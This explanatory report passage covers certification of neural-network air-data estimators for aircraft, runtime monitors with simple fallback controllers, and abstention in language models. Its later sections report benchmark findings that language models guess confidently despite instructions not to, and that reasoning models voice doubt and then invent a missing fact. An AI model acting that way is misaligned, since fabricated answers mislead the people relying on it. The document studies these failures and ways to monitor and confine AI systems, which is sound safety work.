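| Sideslip | Catastrophic, or less if no critical system uses it | Hazardous; minor on landing | Catastrophic | No effect |

In flight, an alert usually lowers the severity by one class, which allows the failure to happen 100 times as often. On the take-off run, the safety assessment assumes an alert removes the danger entirely because the crew can stop. That rating depends heavily on the crew noticing the alert, and at Brisbane in 2018 the pilots took off with a red flag displayed in place of the airspeed.

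Airbus rated the loss of airspeed on the A330 as "major" before Air France 447. The MIDAS analysis rates it as hazardous even with an alert. The design may explain part of the difference, because in MIDAS a loss of dynamic pressure also means losing the angle of attack.

### Parts that break and weights that don't

In MIDAS, the air data computer that reads the probes also runs the network. It has two boards, and if the first fails seriously, the second cuts power to it and reports the fault. Duplicate links carry the data to the flight control computers. The designers built the electronics to level B and chose a programmable chip that is immune to particle strikes, one of the suspected causes of the false data on Qantas 72.

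Engineers combine the failure rates of such parts in a fault tree. They add the rates when any one failure is enough to lose a function, and multiply the probabilities when several failures must happen together. Suppose each board fails once in 10,000 hours and the pitot probe once in 100,000. Both boards would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, but the probe alone would still make the aircraft lose its airspeed reading once in 100,000. That is 100 times the rate allowed for a hazardous failure, so the aircraft needs another complete unit with its own probe.

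A second unit does not protect against errors in the network itself. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, do not wear out and have no failure rate in the usual sense. Two units with the same weights make the same mistake when they receive the same inputs, so if one gives a wrong angle in an updraught, the other will too.

### An uncertainty figure for the output

Brandl, Coppa and Gili (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of a Certifiable Synthetic Sensor for Aerodynamic Angle Estimation*, borrowed a standard method from metrology, the science of measurement, to put an uncertainty on the preliminary MIDAS network:

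1. Take the network's 16 inputs at one moment of a simulated flight.
2. Add random errors to them, drawn from a bell curve.
3. Repeat this many times and record the outputs.
4. Find the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the outputs. Half its width is the uncertainty at that point.

Piaggio, which led the project, had set limits that varied with angle of attack and sideslip. The main zone covered angles of attack from 0° to 15° and sideslip of up to 5° either way, and a wider zone surrounded it. The network missed the specification in two regions. One was at angles of attack below 5° with more than 5° of sideslip to one side. The other was inside the main zone, at angles of attack between 5° and 8° with almost no sideslip. The second failure is more serious because an aircraft can fly in that region without any unusual manoeuvre.

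The uncertainty also varied with what the aircraft was doing, even at the same angle of attack and sideslip. This variation was generally below 1° but reached 3° for angle of attack and 4° for sideslip, so a single uncertainty figure for each pair of angles would be misleading for some pairs. Brandl and colleagues suggest that more training data might reduce the variation.

The method measures how far sensor noise moves the network's output from its nominal value, but not the error in that nominal value. A network that is consistently wrong by 3° would get an excellent score, so an authority would also need the ordinary estimation error.

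Neither figure comes close to the limits for severe failures. A 95 percent range leaves out one output in 20. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a dangerous error to show by flight testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that such errors happen less than once in a billion hours.

### Correct code with the wrong numbers in it

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, controls how people write conventional code. Developers trace the code to written requirements and test it until they have exercised its whole structure. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why these steps provide little assurance for a neural network. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage because every input exercises every neuron.

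The MIDAS network is a small example. With 16 inputs, 24 neurons and one output, it has 433 adjustable numbers. The few lines of code that multiply and add them can be free of errors even when the angle the network outputs is wrong.

Conventional assurance does not guarantee a correct answer either. The A330's 1.2-second hold, which let the false angle of attack through on Qantas 72, was a mistake in the algorithm rather than the coding. But once investigators found it, Airbus could remove that one rule. An engineer who finds a network inaccurate between 5° and 8° has no single weight to correct. Retraining may fix that region and make another less accurate, so the engineer has to repeat the testing.

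EASA's proposed substitute is "learning assurance", evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It starts with an operational design domain, which defines the conditions in which the network has to work. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) treats this domain as central. For air data, it would cover speed, altitude, weight, flap setting and ice on the wing. It would also have to cover vertical wind, which disrupted the MIDAS network's estimates even though wind is not one of its inputs.

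The developer must then show that the training and test data are accurate and cover this domain without serious gaps. The first Turin recordings would probably have failed such a review because they contained almost no steady flight.

EASA also wants generalisation bounds, which are numerical upper limits on the network's error on unseen data. In the simplest case, if n independent test records contain no dangerous error, the true rate of such errors is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 13,000 records, this is about 1 in 4,300 per record. Flight recordings give weaker assurance because consecutive moments of one flight are similar, so the records are not fully independent.

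Robustness tests check that small changes in the inputs don't cause large changes in the output. Brandl and colleagues did something similar. EASA is also exploring mathematical proofs about networks and runtime monitoring. MIDAS has a simple safeguard of this kind, which caps the network's output. Where the network only corrects an initial estimate, the cap keeps a bad correction small, but it can't fix an initial estimate that a blocked pitot tube has already corrupted.

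The FAA worries that this approach relies too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of the trained network and show that the network meets them: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the inputs, and completeness of the data. This suits an air data estimator rather well because the correct output is a single number that a vane on a boom can measure. The correct output is often harder to define for a network that interprets camera images.

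### The rules in December 2026

Europe's rules are still proposals. NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

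A second proposal will incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular fields of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that the proposal would follow in 2026, but as of September it had not appeared. The EASA terms of reference for this work list all the related certification specifications among the texts to change.

In the meantime, EASA applies its concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design. Under the 2024 paper, it will initially accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and only where no learned part needs level A or B. A draft successor, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present.

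The joint industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American engineering body SAE calls ARP6983, is late. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported that a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and that the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That month EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026, with worked examples to follow in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only networks that stay fixed in service, and only up to level C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level.

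The FAA has taken the opposite route, learning from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with narrow, low-risk functions, and it settles new questions in "issue papers" agreed with each applicant. One paper covers a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computing. Collins documented the network's operating domain, training data and test results. That paperwork is a useful precedent, but the function is level D because the pilot can ignore the advice, so the case is a poor precedent for air data. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

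### What job the estimator would do

Whether these rules can accommodate a learned estimator depends on its job. The levels below are estimates based on the MIDAS ratings, and each aircraft's own hazard assessment would decide:

| Job | Likely level | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory figure beside a working airspeed scale | D or C | Possible, case by case |
| Monitor that only alerts the crew | C | Possible, case by case |
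| Monitor that can reject a sensor | B or A | Outside EASA's current limits and ED-324 |
| Sole source for a control law | A | Outside both; no comparable American approval |

A backup airspeed does not belong in the first row. Pilots fly by it once the pitot probes fail, even though it may look advisory while the probes work. An undetected error would then leave them without a valid airspeed and without warning, so the assurance level has to reflect how the backup is used after the probes fail.

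The risk from a monitor is also easy to underrate. If it misses a fault, the aircraft is no worse off than with no monitor, provided that nobody relies on it. But if it wrongly rejects three healthy ADRs, it causes the loss that the MIDAS analysis rates as hazardous. Even if the network votes only when the last two ADRs disagree, a wrong vote would keep the aircraft in normal law on a false speed. EASA won't accept a lower level for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system.

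An alert prompting the crew to check the airspeed is therefore the most promising first use of a learned estimator. Its main risk is frequent false alarms, and a manufacturer can measure their rate on ordinary flights without waiting for a rare failure.

### The case for a formula

The Airbus digital backup speed does a similar job with an equation and is already in service under existing rules. Every term in the equation has a physical meaning, so an engineer can calculate its errors in advance. A reviewer can spot an implausible bump in its lift curve, but cannot check the learned estimator's 433 weights in the same way.

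The lift curve, like a network, is a set of numbers fitted to wind tunnel and flight data, and no requirement specifies their values. Brandl and colleagues add that estimators based on explicit equations have lacked a proper theory of measurement uncertainty just as much as learned ones. Formulas therefore need testing too, but networks are still harder to inspect.

The number of inputs to an estimator matters more than whether its values were learned. Engineers could use a network that predicts lift from only Mach number, angle of attack and flap setting to fill in an ordinary table before the aircraft flew. With 100 values each of Mach number and angle of attack and five flap settings, the table would have 50,000 entries, and engineers could check all of them against wind tunnel data and certify the result as conventional software. A table for all 16 MIDAS inputs, at only ten values each,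 would need ten million billion entries. A design that used learning only for the lift curve and left weight and load factor to the lift equation would therefore be easier to approve.

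## Learned systems that abstain or fall back

When an airliner's computers detect that a measurement may be invalid, they stop using it and continue with the functions that do not need it. A learned system can similarly abstain, which means giving no output when it is likely to be wrong, or fall back to a simpler function. Abstention is often enough for a program that answers questions, because the user can look elsewhere, but a program that flies an aircraft needs a fallback because it must keep controlling the elevator.

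### Six elements of the aircraft design

The aircraft's way of handling doubtful data has six elements, and each has a rough counterpart in machine learning:

| Element | On an aircraft | In a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | The digital backup speed, compared with the measured speeds | A database, a calculation, a second model, or out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data |
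| Threshold with a time delay | On one A330, a disagreement of 16 knots for ten seconds | A minimum confidence, or a disagreement that lasts over several video frames |
| Ladder of lesser functions | Normal, alternate and direct law | Acting alone, proposing an action for approval, supplying information only, stopping |
| Fallback that uses different information | A pitch limit that relies on gyroscopes | A formula, a trusted reference work, or a person |
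| Clear message to the operator | "NAV ALL SPD UNCERTAIN" | A statement of what the system could not determine, and why |
| Rule for returning to full function | On the A350, ten seconds after a third source recovers | A set number of passed checks, or a person's approval |

The simplest learned system that can abstain has only one of these elements, a threshold on its own confidence.

The time delay is hard to apply to a model that answers questions. A flight computer receives a stream of readings from each probe, so it can wait to see whether a disagreement lasts, but the model produces only one answer. The nearest equivalent is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This catches guesses that change between attempts but misses a mistake the model repeats every time, much as voting misses a drift that all three probes share.

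The rule for returning to normal operation is easy to neglect. North of Darwin, 17 seconds of false airspeed left a 787 in secondary mode for the rest of its flight. Operators would have good reason to switch off a monitor that permanently suspended an AI agent after one false alarm.

### Coverage and risk

Machine learning researchers use the term selective prediction for prediction with the option to abstain. Two numbers describe how well it works:

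coverage = answers given / all questions

risk = wrong answers / answers given

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives a confidence for each answer. Someone then marks the answers and sorts them by confidence. The last two columns show what would have happened if the model had answered only at that level of confidence or above.

| Confidence | Questions | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
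| 95% or more | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 85 to 95% | 200 | 20 | 60% | 4.7% |
| 70 to 85% | 200 | 50 | 80% | 9.8% |
| 50 to 70% | 100 | 40 | 90% | 13.1% |
| Below 50% | 100 | 70 | 100% | 18.8% |

A threshold of 85 percent cuts the risk from 18.8 percent to 4.7 percent by withholding 400 answers, of which 160 were wrong and 240 were right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with withholding a right one. If it does four times as much, then by the inequality for dropping an envelope protection, the system should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, and only the top two rows are within that limit.

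Withholding low-confidence answers reduces risk as long as confidence tends to be lower when the answer is wrong, even if the confidence figures are not true probabilities. If every figure were halved, halving the threshold would give the same coverage and risk. But if errors were equally common at every confidence level, the risk would stay at 18.8 percent however many answers the model withheld.

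A threshold is also reliable only for inputs like those used to set it. The MIDAS air data network's errors grew in vertical wind, so a threshold chosen in still air would have been too loose in gusty conditions.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

When a learned system abstains, something else has to take over. Control engineers addressed this in the 1990s with the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a switch transfers control to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still recover the system. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with complex functions, covers the same arrangement under the name runtime assurance. The complex controller can be a neural network because the safety argument does not depend on it.

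What the simple, verified controller can do determines when the monitor must switch to it. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse vehicle at 4 metres per second, and the verified controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres. If the monitor and the brakes need half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 2 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor has to switch when an obstacle is 6 metres away, whatever the learned controller is about to do. At 8 metres per second the distance is 20 metres, so a fast vehicle in a crowded warehouse would spend much of its time braking.

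This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the neural network, but it does depend on the sensor that measures the distance. If the sensor reads 10 metres when the obstacle is 3 metres away, the vehicle hits it even if all the software works correctly. With runtime assurance, developers have to show that the monitor, the simple controller and the data they use can be trusted, rather than the network, and in aviation the data have often been the weak part.

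### What a monitor caught in tests

EASA managed a two-year project that tested the monitoring half of such a design in simulation. The project's final report, Liebherr-Aerospace's *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (2024), describes the aim as catching errors engineers make when designing an airliner's control laws. *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* (Hübener, Luckner and Weber, 2024) explains why ordinary duplication misses such errors. Fly-by-wire computers typically run two separately written programs and compare the outputs, which exposes hardware faults and coding mistakes. But both programs follow the same requirements, so a mistake in the requirements makes both wrong in the same way.

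The project's monitor consisted of 24 simple checks on a simulated VFW614, a small twin-engined jet whose experimental control laws had flown in 1999 and 2000. Some checks tested whether the aircraft had passed a limit of bank, pitch, speed, load factor or angle of attack. Others tested whether it responded to the pilot. One such check tripped if the pilot moved the stick more than halfway to one side and the aircraft rolled at less than 3.4° per second. A third group compared the normal law's commands with those of the much simpler direct law.

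The engineers then broke the normal law in 26 ways, each of which could destroy the aircraft, and ran 857 tests:

| Simulated failure | Tests in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| 17 of the 26 failures, mostly control surfaces running to one extreme | 100% |
| Aileron command frozen | 80% |
| Angle-of-attack protection active when it should not be | 75% |
| High-speed protection active when it should not be | 67% |
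| Pitch protection active when it should not be | 37.5% |

The monitor must detect a failure early enough for the pilot to recover. Chernetsov (2023), in *Test Conditions for Evaluation of FCL-Monitor Effectiveness*, allows the pilot one second to recognise a failure and one more to react, so the monitor must trip at least two seconds before the aircraft passes a catastrophic limit. With the autopilot on, the pilot gets three seconds to react, which raises the margin to four. Liebherr-Aerospace reports that detection rates hardly changed when the team applied this test.

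The monitor did worst against protections that act when they should not. This kind of failure pushed down the nose of Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, but false data caused it on both flights, and the project assumed that all inputs were correct. Liebherr-Aerospace found no documented accident or incident that came directly from a design error in a control law. The flaw behind Qantas 72 was in the logic that filters the inputs, which the project left out.

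One type of check, which trips when the nose moves the opposite way to the stick, might still have helped the Lufthansa crew because gyroscopes can measure the nose's movement without a vane. The team did not test this check with false inputs.

### What the false alarms cost

A monitor that trips without cause removes a working control law. The team ran another 1,348 tests with no failure in them, and Hübener and colleagues give the share in which each check raised a false alarm. Four of the 24 show the range:

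| Check | Normal operation | Gust met once in 1,000 hours | Abrupt manoeuvres | Gust met once in 70,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Elevator command against direct law | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Angle-of-attack limit | 0% | 0.4% | 5.9% | 21.6% |
| Nose moves against the stick | 15.5% | 10.8% | 24.1% | 12.3% |

The percentages should be weighted by how often each condition occurs. A check that trips in 22 percent of encounters with a gust that occurs once in 70,000 hours raises a false alarm from that cause about once in 320,000 hours, but one that trips in 15.5 percent of ordinary manoeuvres would go off on many flights.

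That last check was also the only one to detect a wrongly active pitch protection. Without it, the detection rate for that failure would fall from 37.5 percent to zero. Hübener and colleagues consider it not worth improving. Liebherr-Aerospace keeps it in a reduced monitor of eleven checks but omits it from its final list of recommendations. By the end of the project, no threshold setting had resolved the conflict.

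The team also tried delaying the checks on the aircraft's response so that a brief gust would not trip them, but this did not resolve the problem either. Most failures carried the aircraft out of the normal flight envelope before the delay ran out, and the checks do not operate outside that envelope.

For the study, Liebherr-Aerospace considered one false alarm per 100,000 flight hours acceptable and one per 10 million good. Suppose that dangerous design errors appear once in a billion hours, the customary limit for catastrophic failures. A good check would then raise 100 false alarms for every real one, and an acceptable check would raise 10,000. If one needless reversion in 10,000 destroyed the aircraft, as in the earlier illustration, the acceptable check would cause the loss of one aircraft for each one it saved.

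Some common measures of a monitor's quality are misleading when failures are rare. Chernetsov defines a hit rate as the share of all the monitor's verdicts that are right. Failures made up more than a third of the test cases, but almost every hour in service is free of them, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a hit rate of nearly 100 percent in service.

### Language models that guess

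Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can abstain in plain words by stating that they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The model has no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. The firm then calculates:

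hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer, as a share of all the questions they fail to answer correctly. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models guessed this often even though they were instructed not to guess.

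The formula leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. The published figures allow an estimate of coverage and risk for three of the models. The estimate ignores partly correct answers and uses an accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 derived from the firm's overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

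| Model | All questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer half the questions and is wrong on about one answer in 25. The firm's score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, which gives Argon 46, Gemini 4 Carbon 54 and Opus 48. If a wrong answer counted four times as heavily, the two Gemini models would each score about 40 and Opus about −4. A model that does well when errors are harmless, as in a pub quiz, may therefore be a poor choice for looking up a drug dose.

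The figures also depend on the version of the test. A month earlier, before an update to the questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15 percent for that model, rather than 4. GPT-6 Astra's rate only changed from 51 percent to 50. The gap between the two models is far larger than the effect of the update, but small differences between models probably mean little.

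Models have become better at abstaining over the past year. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. They blame the way most tests are marked. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, guessing can only raise the score, and developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

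### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no correct answer because they leave out a necessary fact or contain a false assumption. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 collections. They made some of the mathematical questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

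Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on well-known mysteries to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Training a model to reason step by step cut abstention by 24 percent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most with ordinary questions. Letting models reason for longer generally raised their accuracy but lowered their abstention further. Carefully worded instructions helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such instructions fix the underlying problem.

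These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind today's best, so the percentages are out of date. Another model marked the responses and agreed with human markers only 88 percent of the time. The effect of reasoning is still informative because it has a plausible cause that does not depend on model size. Reasoning training rewards correct final answers to problems that have one, so it never rewards a refusal.

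In some cases, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning, then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. The 787's test for triggering secondary mode had a similar defect because it ignored AOA speed. Both systems already had the evidence they needed, which is more hopeful than if the evidence were missing, because engineers can connect an existing signal.

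### Where the comparison with aircraft weakens

A vane and a pitot tube measure different things, so either can expose a fault in the other, but a model's confidence and its answer come from the same network. If a false claim appears often in the training data, the network is likely to give that claim as its answer with high confidence, and no confidence threshold will then catch the error.

A confidence signal can be useful without being independent. In the worked example, the confidence came from the same model as the answers, and using it still reduced the risk by three quarters. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier research in which suitable prompts produced estimates of correctness that were more accurate in larger models. But this helps only with errors that come with some sign of doubt. Other errors need a check from outside the network, such as running the code a model has written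 or looking up the case it has cited. Such checks exist only for some tasks, whereas an aircraft always has another physical quantity to measure.

A second model used as a check can fail along with the first, just as three airspeed probes can fail together in the same cloud. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and software accepts an answer only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so at most about 1.2 percent of accepted answers are false. If the models learned from similar data and share half their errors, both are right on 85 percent and both wrong on 5 percent. Up to 5.6 percent of accepted answers are then false, compared with 10 percent for one model alone.

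EASA's project dealt with shared errors by comparing the complex control law with a much simpler one that has its own requirements. The equivalent check for a language model uses a tool that works differently, such as a calculator, rather than another language model.

When a system abstains, it also leaves the pilots with a problem they may not be ready for. The reversion on Air France 447 surprised a crew that had never flown by hand in those conditions. Hübener and colleagues suggest that a monitor might just warn the pilots and let them change the control law themselves, because they know whether they have just hit a gust. This would make false alarms much less harmful, but pilots would have to interpret a rare warning within seconds.

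Selective prediction also makes the handover harder because the person receives the most difficult cases. In the worked example, the model was wrong on 4.7 percent of the answers it gave and would have been wrong on 40 percent of those it withheld. A specialist who sees only the withheld cases should expect to get many of them wrong as well.

The objection is much weaker when nothing is moving. A person whose chatbot declines to answer is no worse off than before asking, and has time to look elsewhere. In a moving vehicle, the fallback should keep the vehicle safe by itself until the person is ready. Airbus' Alternate Autopilot does this by holding an A330 level without any measured airspeed, and the warehouse vehicle does it by stopping.

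Direct law is crude, but engineers understand it and a pilot can land with it. No similarly simple, verified program can finish a legal brief or a piece of research when a language model becomes unreliable. For many such open-ended tasks, the only dependable fallback is to stop, and stopping halfway can itself do damage, for example if an agent has moved half the records from one database to another.

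Designers can still verify limits on what the system does, even if they cannot verify how well it performs. A simple program can confine an agent to a copy of the database, check the totals when the agent finishes, and replace the original with the copy only if they match. If the agent stops early or fails the check, its operators delete the copy. This protects the records against loss, but an agent that puts a correct total in the wrong account would still pass.
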